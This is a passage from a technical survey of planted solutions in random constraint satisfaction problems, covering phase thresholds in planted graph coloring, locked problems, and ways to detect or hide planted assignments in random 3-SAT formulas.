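c/(q − 1)².

With five colors and an average degree of 12, the bias falls by a quarter each round, leaving 0.3% of it after 20 rounds. At an average degree of 20, it grows by a quarter each round and is 87 times larger after 20 rounds. The uniform fixed point is therefore stable below the Kesten–Stigum threshold and unstable above it. Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007), in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, had already derived the same threshold for graphs without a planted coloring. There, an arbitrary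 disturbance changes sign and shrinks by a factor of q − 1 at each step. Its square shrinks by a factor of (q − 1)², while the number of vertices it reaches grows by a factor of c.

Random starting messages always resemble the planted coloring slightly by chance. Below the threshold this resemblance dies out, and the messages settle at the values they would have in an ordinary random graph. The cavity method uses these messages to calculate how many colorings there are and how they group together, so Krzakala and Zdeborová conclude that the planted graph has the same properties as a random one, except that it also contains the planted coloring and its close variants. The more elaborate equations that describe groups of colorings lead to the same conclusion, because they also have a solution that does not depend on the planted coloring.

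This is a weaker claim than contiguity, because the planted coloring and its variants also count towards Z. If there are enough of them, a slow test that counts colorings succeeds even though belief propagation detects nothing unusual.

### Five colors at increasing density

A cluster is a set of colorings that can be reached from one another by recoloring a few vertices at a time. As edges are added, the colorings of a random graph first form one large cluster, then split into many, and finally disappear. The table describes a planted graph with five colors through these changes. "Detectable" means that some test can almost always tell correctly whether a graph is planted or random.

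| Average degree | Colorings of the planted graph | Detectable in principle | Detectable efficiently | Finding a coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.84 | Nearly all in one cluster | No | No | Easy in practice |
| 12.84 to 13.23 | Exponentially many similar clusters, one of them planted | No | No | Probably still easy |
| 13.23 to 13.67 | Mostly in the planted cluster | Yes, by counting colorings | No known test | Probably hard from about 13.55 |
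| 13.67 to 16 | Only in the planted cluster | Yes, by exhaustive search | No known test | No known efficient method |
| Above 16 | Only in the planted cluster | Yes | Yes | Easy with belief propagation |

**Up to 12.84.** Zdeborová and Krząkała place the clustering threshold at 12.837. Smaller clusters appear at lower densities, and from about 12.1 there are exponentially many, but together they hold a negligible share of the colorings. Below the threshold, even when belief propagation starts from the planted coloring, its messages return to 1/q. The planted colors of vertices far from a given vertex then give no information about its color.

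**From 12.84 to 13.23.** The large cluster has now split into exponentially many, each holding an exponentially small share of the colorings. Belief propagation has a second fixed point, biased towards the planted coloring, but reaches it only when started near that coloring. The equations for this fixed point are the same as those for the cluster around a typical coloring of a random graph, so the planted cluster is one of many similar ones. Even with unlimited time, nobody could identify the planted cluster, because every coloring is about equally likely to be the planted one.

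**Condensation at 13.23.** Suppose the planted cluster contains exp(s·n) colorings, and let exp(Σ·n) be the average number of clusters of this kind in a random graph. The product of the two gives the average number of colorings, so

Σ + s = ln q + (c/2)·ln(1 − 1/q).

Adding edges lowers Σ, which reaches zero at the condensation threshold. Above this threshold, a random graph almost never has a cluster of this kind, and most of its colorings lie in a few smaller clusters. A planted graph has such a cluster by construction. Since Σ is now negative, s exceeds the exponent of E_Q[Z], so the planted cluster alone contains more colorings than a random graph has on average. Counting colorings detects this excess. A uniformly random coloring of the planted graph would also probably lie in the planted cluster and so resemble the planted coloring, but nobody knows how to sample one efficiently.

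The difference in the number of colorings is easiest to calculate when q is large. Near the colorability threshold, where c is about 2q ln q, a vertex has about 2 ln q neighbors of each color other than its own. The probability that it has no neighbor of a given other color is about 1/q². There are q − 1 other colors, so about n/q vertices have one alternative color available, and the planted cluster contains roughly 2^(n/q) colorings. According to the formulas of Zdeborová and Krząkała, a random graph just below the threshold has only about 2^(n/(2q)) colorings, so the planted graph has about the square of the usual number.

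**From 13.23 to 13.67.** Random graphs in this range still have colorings, but finding one seems to become hard before colorings disappear. Krząkała and Zdeborová (2007), in *Phase Transitions and Computational Difficulty in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, explain why with a simple procedure that starts with no edges, adds them one at a time, and repairs the coloring whenever a new edge joins two vertices of the same color. At the clustering threshold, the procedure becomes confined to one cluster, but it can continue as long as that cluster survives. If a new edge joins two vertices that are frozen in the same color throughout the cluster, the cluster disappears. As frozen vertices appear, the number of vertices that must be recolored after adding an edge grows without limit. For five colors, the clusters that hold most colorings become frozen at about 13.55, just before colorings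 disappear at 13.669.

**From 13.67 to 16.** A random graph in this range has no coloring, although the average number of colorings stays above one until the average degree c reaches about 14.43. At c = 14 it is exp(0.047·n). This average comes from exceptionally rare graphs with a large cluster of colorings, and planting produces such graphs. The algorithms that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried in this range all failed. The stability of the uniform fixed point explains this better than frozen vertices do, because the planted cluster has no frozen vertices until about 14.04. While that fixed point is stable, a search that starts far from the planted cluster gets no indication of where it lies.

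**Above 16**, belief propagation amplifies a random start's accidental bias towards the planted coloring and converges to the planted fixed point. Repeatedly fixing a vertex in its most likely color and rerunning the algorithm then produces a coloring in time proportional to n.

### Other numbers of colors

With three colors, the clustering, condensation and Kesten–Stigum thresholds are all at an average degree of 4. The table, based on the same cavity calculations, shows how these thresholds separate as the number of colors grows.

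| Colors | Clustering | Condensation | Colorability | (q − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.69 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.35 | 8.46 | 8.90 | 9 |
| 5 | 12.84 | 13.23 | 13.67 | 16 |
| 7 | 22.71 | 24.01 | 24.46 | 36 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 42.9 | 81 |

The hard region requires belief propagation to have two fixed points at once, a planted one that contains information about the hidden coloring and a uniform one that is still stable and keeps the algorithm from reaching the planted one. With three colors, this never happens. The planted fixed point separates from the uniform one at c = 4, where the uniform one becomes unstable, and moves away from it gradually as the density increases. Two colorings in the same cluster agree on a third of the vertices at c = 4, as unrelated colorings do, and on slightly more just above it. Belief propagation can detect planting as soon as detection is possible at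 all, so Krzakala and Zdeborová consider planted 3-coloring easy at every density.

With four or more colors, the planted fixed point appears suddenly, at a distance from the uniform one, while the uniform one is still stable. This leaves a range of average degrees between the condensation threshold and (q − 1)². The range is narrow for four colors, from 8.46 to 9, but for ten it extends from 42.5 to 81. It keeps growing with q because (q − 1)² increases much faster than the condensation threshold, which is about 2q ln q.

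With more colors, a coloring can also be hidden completely in a graph that is hard to color. With nine or more colors, the clusters that hold most of the colorings freeze before condensation. With ten colors, they freeze at an average degree of 41.5. For large q, they freeze near q ln q, about half the condensation threshold. Zdeborová and Krząkała mention as an open problem whether any polynomial algorithm can color random graphs at (1 + ε)·q ln q for every large q. Between freezing and condensation, no test can reliably recognize a planted graph, and no known algorithm has been proved to color either planted or random graphs. With five colors, condensation comes first, so a slow test can already detect planting at the density where coloring becomes hard.

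### The experiments

Walk-COL is a local search that picks a random vertex with the same color as one of its neighbors and proposes a random new color for it. It accepts the change if this lowers the number of vertices in conflict, and otherwise accepts it with a small probability, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. Krzakala and Zdeborová ran it with five colors on a random graph and a planted graph, each with 100,000 vertices and a density below the colorability threshold. They plotted the fraction of edges whose ends had the same color against running time, and saw no difference between the two curves. One would expect this if the search never comes near the planted cluster. The result supports the theory only weakly, however, because it comes from one algorithm on one pair of graphs.

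In Zdeborová and Krząkała's earlier experiments on random graphs, Walk-COL colored graphs with up to 200,000 vertices beyond the clustering threshold for three and four colors, in time proportional to the number of vertices. A version of belief propagation that fixes the color of one vertex at a time found colorings even beyond condensation. These results are why the onset of difficulty is placed at freezing rather than at clustering. But Bapst, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2014), in *The Condensation Phase Transition in Random Graph Coloring*, warn that it is unclear whether such experiments are reliable or carry over to larger numbers of colors.

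Belief propagation experiments on planted graphs are a more direct test. Krzakala and Zdeborová again used five colors and 100,000 vertices, and compared random starting messages with messages set to the planted coloring. The algorithm started from the planted coloring returned to the uniform fixed point below the clustering threshold and stayed near the planted coloring above it. It found the planted coloring from random messages only above an average degree of 16. The fraction of vertices frozen in their planted colors also matched the theoretical curve.

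The last experiment used simulated annealing, which recolors vertices at random while gradually lowering a temperature. At temperature T, a change that creates one more edge with equal colors at its ends is accepted with probability exp(−1/T). The planted graphs had 500,000 vertices and an average degree of 20, above the threshold of 16. For this degree, the theory predicts that the uniform state becomes unstable below

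T = 1/ln((q − 1 + c)/(c − (q − 1)²)) = 1/ln 6 ≈ 0.56.

The researchers lowered the temperature by 0.01 to 0.00001 per sweep through the graph. When they cooled too quickly, the search passed the predicted temperature and became stuck with some conflicts left, much as a liquid that cools too fast turns into a glass instead of a crystal. When they cooled slowly enough, it switched to the planted coloring near that temperature. At the slowest rate, lowering the temperature by one takes 100,000 sweeps, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ attempted changes in a graph of this size.

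As c falls to 16, the predicted temperature falls to zero. Below 16, the uniform state remains stable however low the temperature, and a search would have to cross a barrier that grows in proportion to n to leave it. This is a physical argument for why local searches fail there, and it does not cover other kinds of algorithms.

### A proof for the condensation threshold

Bapst and colleagues proved that condensation occurs exactly where the cavity method predicts, provided the number of colors q exceeds an unspecified constant. The threshold is the unique point between (2q − 1)·ln q − 2 and (2q − 1)·ln q − 1 at which an explicit function Σ(c) reaches zero.

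Their proof compares the size of the planted cluster with the average number of colorings, as in the condensation argument for five colors. To calculate the cluster's size, they list for each vertex all the colors it takes anywhere in the cluster. If two adjacent vertices have no listed color in common, they can never get the same color, so deleting the edge between them doesn't change the count. The remaining graph consists mostly of small trees, whose colorings from these lists are easy to count.

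Coja-Oghlan and colleagues later proved that condensation is also the point where planting becomes detectable, for any number of colors from three up. The figure of 13.23 for five colors, however, comes from solving the cavity equations numerically. The asymptotic formula for large q gives 13.10, which is close for so few colors.

Random graphs seem hardest to color near the colorability threshold, which lies above the condensation threshold, where planted graphs become statistically distinguishable from random ones. Bapst and colleagues therefore argue that experiments on random graphs near the colorability threshold are not conclusive about planted graphs, which might be easier to color or hard for a different reason. The runs on planted graphs at densities between 13.67 and 16 test their difficulty directly, but only for the algorithms that were tried.

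### Locked problems

In Zdeborová and Krzakala's locked problems, a planted solution can be the only solution. A constraint is locked if, whenever it is satisfied, changing any one of its variables violates it. A problem is locked if all its constraints are locked and every variable appears in at least two of them. In 2-in-4 satisfiability, for example, exactly two of the four variables in each constraint must be true. Changing one variable in a solution violates every constraint that contains it, and repairing each of those constraints requires changing another variable. Those changes violate further constraints, and the process can stop only when the changed variables form cycles, most of which are long in a sparse random instance.

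Once each variable appears in more than about 2.513 constraints on average, typical solutions of 2-in-4 satisfiability are isolated. Moving between them requires changing a constant fraction of the variables, so each cluster contains a single solution. This removes the cause of early condensation, because the planted cluster cannot outnumber the solutions of a random instance until those have almost disappeared.

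The point where they disappear is easy to calculate. Of the 16 settings of four variables, six have exactly two true values. With n variables that appear in l constraints each on average, there are ln/4 constraints, and the average number of solutions is about

2ⁿ·(6/16)^(ln/4).

The expected number of solutions of a random instance falls to one at l = 4 ln 2/ln(8/3) ≈ 2.827. Zdeborová and Krzakala conjecture, with support from numerical second moment calculations, that planted and random instances share their typical properties up to this threshold. Beyond it, a random instance has no solution, and a planted one has with high probability only the planted solution and its mirror image, in which true and false are exchanged. In problems without this symmetry, the planted instance has only the planted solution.

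For problems in which exactly R of every K variables must be true and every variable appears in the same number L of constraints, they give most of a proof. It has two parts:

- For solutions far from the planted one, they calculate the average number at each distance. Numerical evaluation of the formula shows that this number is exponentially small beyond the threshold, apart from the mirror image where there is one.
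- For solutions close by, suppose that a small set of N₁ variables has changed. In a random instance, such a set touches nearly (L − 1)·N₁ different constraints or more. Each of them must contain at least two changed variables, so these variables need nearly 2(L − 1)·N₁ places in constraints. They have only L·N₁, which is too few when L is at least 3.

The Kesten–Stigum threshold follows from the same bias calculation as for coloring. If one variable in a 2-in-4 constraint is true, each of the other three is true with probability 1/3. A small bias shrinks by a factor of 9 when it passes between variables in the same constraint. Each constraint has three other variables, so the bias starts to grow when a variable reached through one constraint belongs to three other constraints on average. In the random instances that Zdeborová and Krzakala used, this happens at l ≈ 3.434.

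At densities between 2.827 and 3.434, the planted solution and its mirror image are the only solutions, and no known efficient algorithm finds them. In experiments with 5,000 instances for each size and density, belief propagation with random starting messages converged either to one of the two solutions or very close to the uniform point. Above 3.434 it found a solution in time proportional to n, and its convergence time rose sharply near the threshold on both sides. The range is wider for longer constraints, running from 4.276 to 7.039 when four of eight variables must be true and from 5.586 to 11 when six of twelve must be.

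A locked problem can be easy to solve even when the uniform fixed point of belief propagation is stable. In one such problem, each constraint requires an odd number of its four variables to be true, so knowing the value of one variable gives no information about any other single variable. Any bias therefore disappears in one step, and the uniform fixed point is stable at every density. But the constraints are linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time. Krzakala and Zdeborová acknowledge this exception for a closely related physical model. No such shortcut is known for coloring or 2-in-4 satisfiability.

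A planted 5-coloring, by contrast, is never the graph's only 5-coloring. Even at an average degree of 16, about 7% of the vertices could switch to another color because none of their neighbors have it. Most of these switches do not interfere with each other, so the number of colorings is still exponential in n. An algorithm that colors the graph will therefore almost certainly find a different coloring from the planted one.

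The difference also affects how well planted instances match the rare random instances that are solvable. If every solvable instance has the same number of solutions, the likelihood ratio Z/E_Q[Z] is the same for all of them, so planting gives the same distribution as drawing random instances and keeping only the solvable ones. Zdeborová and Krzakala expect this to hold for the symmetric locked problems at every density, but not for coloring. Above the colorability threshold, most of the rare random graphs that are still colorable have a smaller cluster of colorings than a planted graph does, so someone who could count colorings could tell the two apart.

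## Why ordinary planted satisfiability formulas betray their solution

The obvious way to plant a solution in 3-SAT is to pick a hidden assignment at random and draw each clause uniformly from those the assignment satisfies. The likelihood ratio is then exactly Z/E_Q[Z], without the corrections that coloring needs. Although a planted coloring can't be detected below the condensation threshold, a large planted 3-SAT formula is easy to recognize at any fixed density by counting how often each variable appears with and without a negation.

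### Four literals in seven

Three variables can appear in a clause with eight patterns of signs, and the hidden assignment rules out the one that makes all three literals false. Of the other seven patterns, three have one true literal, three have two and one has three. Together they contain 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 true literals out of 21, so a literal agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, attribute how easy such formulas are to solve to this imbalance. For clauses of k literals the probability is 2ᵏ⁻¹/(2ᵏ − 1), which approaches one half as k grows but always stays above it.

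*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) classifies planting methods by their distribution complexity r, the smallest number of literals in a clause whose truth values under the planted assignment are not jointly uniform. In ordinary planted formulas, single literals are already biased, so r = 1, the lowest possible value.

At a density of α = 4.2 clauses per variable, just below the point where random formulas stop having solutions, each variable appears 12.6 times on average. About 7.2 of these appearances agree in sign with the hidden assignment, and 5.4 disagree. The two counts approximately follow independent Poisson distributions, so their difference has mean 1.8 and standard deviation √12.6 ≈ 3.55. If we set each variable to its more frequent sign and break ties at random, about 69% of the variables match the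 hidden assignment.

### A test that counts literals

Someone who does not know the hidden assignment cannot count agreements with it. But planting pushes the positive and negative counts of a variable apart whichever value is hidden. Let D_i be the number of positive appearances of variable i minus the number of negative ones, and let

T = Σ D_i².

In a random formula, D_i has mean 0 and variance 12.6 at this density, so each variable adds 12.6 to T on average. In a planted formula, the mean of D_i is +1.8 or −1.8, so the average contribution rises to 12.6 + 1.8² = 15.84. The standard deviation of D_i² in a random formula is √(2 × 12.6² + 12.6) ≈ 18.2.

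With 1,000 variables, planting raises the expected value of T by 3,240. If we treat the variables as independent, the standard deviation of T in random formulas is 18.2 × √1,000 ≈ 575, so the planted average is about 5.6 standard deviations above the random one. (Fixing the number of clauses makes the variables slightly dependent and lowers 18.2 to 17.8.) A cutoff halfway between the two averages misclassifies fewer than 1% of formulas of either kind.

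| Clauses per variable | Variables that a majority vote gets right | Separation for 1,000 variables, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1.3 |
| 4.2 | 69% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 87% | 27 |
| 50 | 96% | 68 |

For other densities, planting adds about (3α/7)²·n to the test statistic, whose standard deviation is about 3√2·α·√n. The two models are therefore separated by about 0.043·α·√n standard deviations. At any fixed α, this separation grows without limit as n increases, so the test becomes almost always right and the two models are not contiguous at any density. At α = 0.1, a separation of five standard deviations takes about 1.3 million variables.

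The number of clauses needed to tell a planted formula from a random one grows only like √n. Berthet (2014) proves this in *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* with a simpler test. The test uses only the first literal of each clause. For every variable that appears at least twice among these literals, it checks whether the first two appearances have the same sign. The probability that they do is 1/2 in a random formula. In a planted one it is 25/49, because both appearances agree with the hidden assignment with probability 16/49 and both disagree with probability 9/49.

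No test works with far fewer clauses. If no variable appears in two clauses, each clause independently rules out one of the eight settings of its variables, so Z equals its average exactly and the likelihood ratio is one. With a million variables and 100 clauses, the probability that any variable appears twice is below 5%, so even a test with unlimited computing power could do little better than guessing. Berthet concludes that order √n clauses are necessary and sufficient. The sign test is fast and needs only a constant factor more clauses than the best possible test. Ordinary planted k-SAT therefore has no range of densities like the one in 5-coloring, where only a slow test is known to work.

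### Why the number of solutions falls short of its average

The same bias appears in the number of solutions. Take two clauses on five variables that share only the variable x. If x has the same sign in both, as in "x or a or b" and "x or c or d", setting x to true leaves 16 choices for the other four variables and setting it to false leaves 3 × 3 = 9, for a total of 25 solutions. If x is negated in one of the clauses, either value of x leaves 4 × 3 = 12 choices, for a total of 24. Planting generates each formula with probability proportional to its number of solutions, so same-sign pairs appear with probability 25/(25 + 24) = 25/49, as before.

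A large random formula contains many such pairs, about half of each kind. A same-sign pair multiplies the expected number of solutions by 50/49 and an opposite-sign pair by 48/49. One of each gives

(50/49)·(48/49) = 2400/2401,

which is slightly less than one. With a number of pairs proportional to n, the shortfall becomes exponential in n. The average E_Q[Z] does not show this loss, because rare formulas with a surplus of same-sign pairs have so many more solutions that they make up for it.

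Berthet uses this argument to prove that for every k ≥ 2 and every density there is a constant c > 0 such that Z is below exp(−cn)·E_Q[Z] in almost all random formulas. The proof uses at most one pair of appearances per variable, although at α = 4.2 a variable has about 79 pairs on average, so the c it gives is far too small to serve as an estimate.

The second moment fails as well. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, calculate how many solutions of a planted formula agree with the hidden assignment on a fraction a of the variables. For 3-SAT the expected number is about exp(n·G(a)), where

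G(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + α·ln((6 + a³)/7).

The first two terms count assignments and are symmetric around a = 1/2. The last term increases with a, so the maximum is always above 1/2. At α = 4.2 it is at a ≈ 0.75, where G is about 0.200, compared with 0.132 at a = 1/2. Planting therefore raises the average number of solutions from about exp(0.132·n) to about exp(0.200·n). The ratio of the planted average to the random one equals E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]², so E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² also grows exponentially in n.

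### No neutral starting point for belief propagation

Uniform messages are a fixed point of belief propagation in coloring, but not in 3-SAT. If y and z are each equally likely to be true or false, the clause "x or y or z" holds with certainty when x is true and with probability 3/4 when x is false. Scaled to sum to 1, the message from the clause to x is 4/7 for true and 3/7 for false. A variable that appears more often without a negation than with one therefore leans towards true after one round, whether or not the formula has a planted solution.

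Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, turn this into a general condition. Suppose each sign pattern with r true literals gets the weight λ_r, and the weights of all allowed patterns add up to one. A uniform fixed point exists only if

Σ C(k − 1, r − 1)·λ_r = 1/2, summed over r from 1 to k,

where C(k − 1, r − 1) is the number of ways to choose which r − 1 of the other k − 1 literals are true. The left side is the probability that a given literal is true. With equal weights of 1/7 for k = 3 it is (1 + 2 + 1)/7 = 4/7, so the condition fails.

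The same researchers place the condensation threshold of random 3-SAT at about 3.86 clauses per variable. Literal counts reveal ordinary planting at much lower densities, so this threshold does not determine whether the planting can be detected.

In *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues compare the hidden assignment to an external magnetic field. They treat each variable as a small magnet that points up or down, and calculate that the clauses push it towards its hidden value with an average strength of 3α/56. This push exists at every density, with no phase transition between formulas where a search can follow it and formulas where it cannot. They tested WalkSAT, a local search that repeatedly flips variables in violated clauses, and could handle formulas with about 10,000 variables. Its running time grew only like n^1.58 at the hardest density,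 whereas on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold it grew exponentially.

Jia and colleagues ran survey propagation, a more elaborate relative of belief propagation, on formulas with 10,000 variables. It solved ordinary planted formulas up to a density of 5.6, and random ones up to 4.25. The limit for random formulas could not be much higher, since they have no solutions beyond about 4.27. But survey propagation also failed at 4.25 on planted formulas with rebalanced literals, which are satisfiable at every density. The literal bias therefore explains the difference better than the existence of a solution does.

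### From a bias to a complete solution

A majority vote that is 69% correct does not satisfy the formula, but its accuracy improves quickly with density. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary planted formulas as solvable in linear time by such a vote. The vote alone gets every variable right only if the density grows with n. The chance of getting one variable wrong falls roughly like exp(−0.031·α), so getting all n right takes about 32 ln n clauses per variable, or more than 200 when n = 1,000.

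Much lower densities are enough if one uses the clauses to correct the first guess. The useful clauses are those that support a variable, meaning that only that variable's hidden value satisfies the clause. A variable has 3α/7 supporting clauses on average, and it has none with probability about exp(−3α/7), which is 17% at α = 4.2 and 0.02% at α = 20.

In *Phase transition for Local Search on planted SAT*, Bulatov and Skvortsov (2008) study the simplest local search, which starts from a random assignment and flips a variable only if this increases the number of satisfied clauses. They prove that it almost always finds a solution if the density stays above κ ln n for some κ > 7/6. It almost always fails if the density stays above any positive constant but below κ ln n for some κ < 7/6. For 1,000 variables, the boundary would be at a density of about 8, although the theorem concerns the limit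 of large n.

A rough count explains the constant. The search can get stuck when two variables, x and y, are both wrong, each has only one supporting clause, and y's clause also contains x. Correcting x would satisfy x's clause but violate y's, and correcting y gains nothing while x is wrong. Ignoring powers of ln n, the number of such pairs is about n·exp(−6α/7), which tends to zero once α exceeds (7/6)·ln n by a constant factor.

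Spectral methods use pairs of literals. Two literals in the same planted clause are both true with probability 2/7 and both false with probability 1/7, whereas both probabilities are 1/4 in a random formula. If a matrix records how often each pair of literals shares a clause, its eigenvectors (the vectors it only rescales) therefore tend to separate the true literals from the false ones. Feldman and colleagues cite a spectral algorithm by Flaxman that they say needs on the order of n log n clauses.

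Warning propagation works at a large constant density. It keeps a preferred value for each variable. If the preferred values of the other variables in a clause all fail to satisfy it, the algorithm sends the remaining variable a warning to satisfy that clause. Each variable's preferred value is then set to the one favored by most of its warnings. At the start most preferred values are unreliable, but because of the 4/7 bias, correct warnings outnumber wrong ones on average. As the preferred values improve, the remaining warnings come mainly from supporting clauses.

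Feige, Mossel and Vilenchik proved that this succeeds on planted formulas with probability 1 − exp(−O(α)). According to *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008), the process settles after at most order ln n rounds and fixes all but a fraction exp(−O(α)) of the variables correctly. The remaining variables form a formula with a tree structure, which can be solved in linear time. The method works despite unsupported variables because it only has to find a solution, not necessarily the planted one.

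### Dense satisfiable formulas

A natural benchmark for planting is to draw random formulas and keep only the satisfiable ones. Below the satisfiability threshold, almost all formulas are satisfiable, so those kept have balanced literals and differ clearly from ordinary planted ones. Above the threshold, satisfiable formulas are rare, and at high density they resemble planted formulas.

Planting gives each formula a probability proportional to Z, its number of solutions, while the benchmark gives every satisfiable formula the same probability. If Z̄ is the average of Z over satisfiable formulas, a formula's benchmark probability is Z̄/Z times its planted probability. Since Z is at least one, any event has a benchmark probability of at most Z̄ times its planted probability. At high density, nearly all variables have the same value in every solution, so Z̄ is small enough for many results about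 planted formulas to carry over to the benchmark. *On the diameter of the set of satisfying assignments* (2009) uses such a comparison to study how far apart the solutions of satisfiable random formulas can be.

Altarelli, Monasson and Zamponi, in *Can rare SAT formulas be easily recognized?*, use methods from statistical physics to estimate the difference between the two distributions. They find that the relative entropy (the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) is of order n·exp(−O(α)). At a fixed density the relative entropy still grows with n, so the two distributions need not be indistinguishable, but the difference per variable is tiny. If the density exceeds (7/3)·ln n by a constant factor, almost every planted formula has no unsupported variables, and the hidden assignment is typically its only solution. Planting a solution then gives almost the same distribution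 as generating random formulas and keeping the satisfiable ones, as in locked problems.

The rare satisfiable formulas therefore have the literal bias too. Altarelli and colleagues argue that warning propagation should solve most of them, although their calculation is not a proof. Rigorous work supports these conclusions at sufficiently large constant densities. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) considers a third way of generating formulas, in which clauses arrive one at a time and any that would make the formula unsatisfiable are rejected. It reports that all three kinds of formula have a single cluster of solutions and that the same algorithm solves them.

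These results are consistent with Feige's hypothesis that, however large the constant density, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify most random 3-SAT formulas as unsatisfiable without ever wrongly certifying a satisfiable one. Warning propagation may fail on a few satisfiable formulas, so its failure to find a solution doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Literal counts don't prove it either, because every variable in a satisfiable formula can appear equally often with each sign.

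## Clause distributions that hide a satisfying assignment better

Ordinary planting makes all seven satisfying sign patterns of a 3-SAT clause equally likely, so 4/7 of the literals, rather than half, are true under the hidden assignment. A generator can remove this bias by choosing some patterns more often than others. Feldman and colleagues credit Barthel and colleagues with noticing that changing the shares of clauses with one, two and three true literals can make planted formulas harder to solve.

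To measure how much the shares reveal, count a true literal as +1 and a false one as −1. Let b₁ be the average value of a literal, b₂ the average product of two literals in the same clause, and b₃ the average product of all three. Adding up the cases gives

b₁ = (−p₁ + p₂ + 3p₃)/3,

b₂ = (−p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃)/3,

b₃ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃.

If the signs were independent of the hidden assignment, all three biases would be zero, but the assignment would violate one clause in eight. A planted formula therefore always has some bias. A better choice of shares can only move the bias from single literals to pairs, or from pairs to triples, where a test needs more clauses to detect it.

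| Planting | p₁, p₂, p₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 0.143 | −0.143 | 0.143 |
| Assignment and its complement | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Weight q = 0.618 | 0.573, 0.354, 0.073 | 0 | −0.236 | 0.292 |
| Weight q = 0.5 | 0.632, 0.316, 0.053 | −0.053 | −0.263 | 0.368 |
| Parity | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### An assignment and its complement

Achlioptas and colleagues hide two solutions, an assignment and its complement, which reverses every value. They reject any clause that either solution violates, so each remaining clause has at least one true and one false literal under both. Every variable then appears about equally often with and without a negation, so counting literals reveals nothing about the hidden solutions.

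The same symmetry changes where the other solutions lie. The expected number of solutions that agree with the hidden assignment on a fraction a of the variables is about exp(n·G(a)), where

G(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + α·ln(1 − a(1 − a)/2).

This function is symmetric around a = 1/2, and its maximum stays there until the density reaches 3.5 clauses per variable. So, unlike in ordinary planted formulas, a local search that starts from a random assignment is not initially biased toward or away from the hidden one.

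In their experiments, the new formulas were about as hard as random ones for most solvers:

- zChaff is a complete solver, meaning that it searches systematically and can prove that a formula has no solution. Achlioptas and colleagues ran it on formulas with 1,000 or 3,000 variables at densities from 20 to 60, since formulas of this size near the satisfiability threshold were out of reach. It needed almost as many guesses for formulas with two hidden solutions as for unsatisfiable random ones, and between 100 and 100,000 times fewer for ordinary planted formulas.
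- Satz, another complete solver, found all three kinds about equally hard at 3,000 variables. It always tries "false" first, so it ignored the literal bias even where there was one.
- Survey propagation, with 10,000 variables, solved formulas with two hidden solutions up to a density of about 4.8. This lies between its limits for random formulas and for ordinary planted ones.
- WalkSAT, with 10,000 variables, took the same time on these formulas as on random ones below the satisfiability threshold. At a density of about 4.2, 100 million flips were no longer enough.

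When WalkSAT started from an assignment that agreed with one of the hidden solutions on 75% of the variables, it solved the formulas much faster, so the hard part is moving away from the midpoint between the two solutions. At a density of 4.25, the median running time still seemed to grow only polynomially for formulas of 100 to 2,000 variables. Jia and colleagues, citing Barthel and colleagues, explain that once a few variables happen to agree with one of the solutions, neighboring variables tend to agree with it too. This happens because the pair products are more strongly biased than in ordinary planting.

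### Weighting clauses by their true literals

Jia and colleagues hide a single assignment and give each sign pattern with t true literals a probability proportional to qᵗ. Here q is a weight and has nothing to do with colors. Ordinary planting corresponds to q = 1, and smaller weights make clauses with several true literals rarer. Single literals are balanced when

(1 − q)(1 + q)² = 1,

which gives q = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

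At this weight, the simplest solving heuristic performs exactly as it does on random formulas. The heuristic satisfies any clause that has only one literal left, and otherwise sets a random literal to true. A calculation with differential equations shows that it succeeds with positive probability up to 8/3 clauses per variable on both kinds of formula. Achlioptas and colleagues had found the same limit for formulas with two hidden solutions, compared with 2.679 for ordinary planted formulas.

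Below q = 0.618, most literals are false under the hidden assignment. Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive, because a solver that follows the majority of signs moves away from the hidden solution. At low densities, it finds other solutions in that direction. For q = 0.5, these other solutions disappear at a density of at most 5.6, above which only solutions close to the hidden assignment remain. The last to disappear would agree with the hidden assignment on only about a quarter of the variables.

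The experiments are consistent with this. With 200 variables, balanced formulas were about as hard for zChaff as random ones, and its running time on deceptive formulas peaked near the density where the alternative solutions should disappear. WalkSAT failed on the most deceptive formulas, for example at q = 0.4 and densities above about 5, even after 10,000 attempts of 10,000 steps each. As the number of variables increased from 50 to 600 at a density of 5.5, its median running time grew polynomially for ordinary planted formulas and those with two hidden solutions. It grew exponentially at q = 0.618, and faster still at q = 0.5 and q = 0.3.

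These formulas are too small to establish how running times grow with formula size. Deceptive formulas also mislead only solvers that favor each variable's majority sign. At q = 0.3, about 42% of the literals are true, slightly further from one half than the 57% in ordinary planted formulas, so counting literals detects the deceptive formulas slightly more easily. At a density of 5.5, someone who knew about the deception could set each variable against its majority sign and get about 73% of the variables right.

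### Weighted solutions and quiet planting for k-SAT

Balanced weights also allow random k-SAT to have a quiet planting. Krzakala and colleagues allow any weights λ_t for sign patterns with t true literals, as long as single literals are balanced. Their generator has three steps:

1. Choose the variables of each clause at random, as in a random formula.
2. Choose a hidden assignment with half the variables true and half false.
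3. For each clause, draw the number of true literals t with probability C(k, t)·λ_t, then choose at random which t literals are true and set the signs accordingly.

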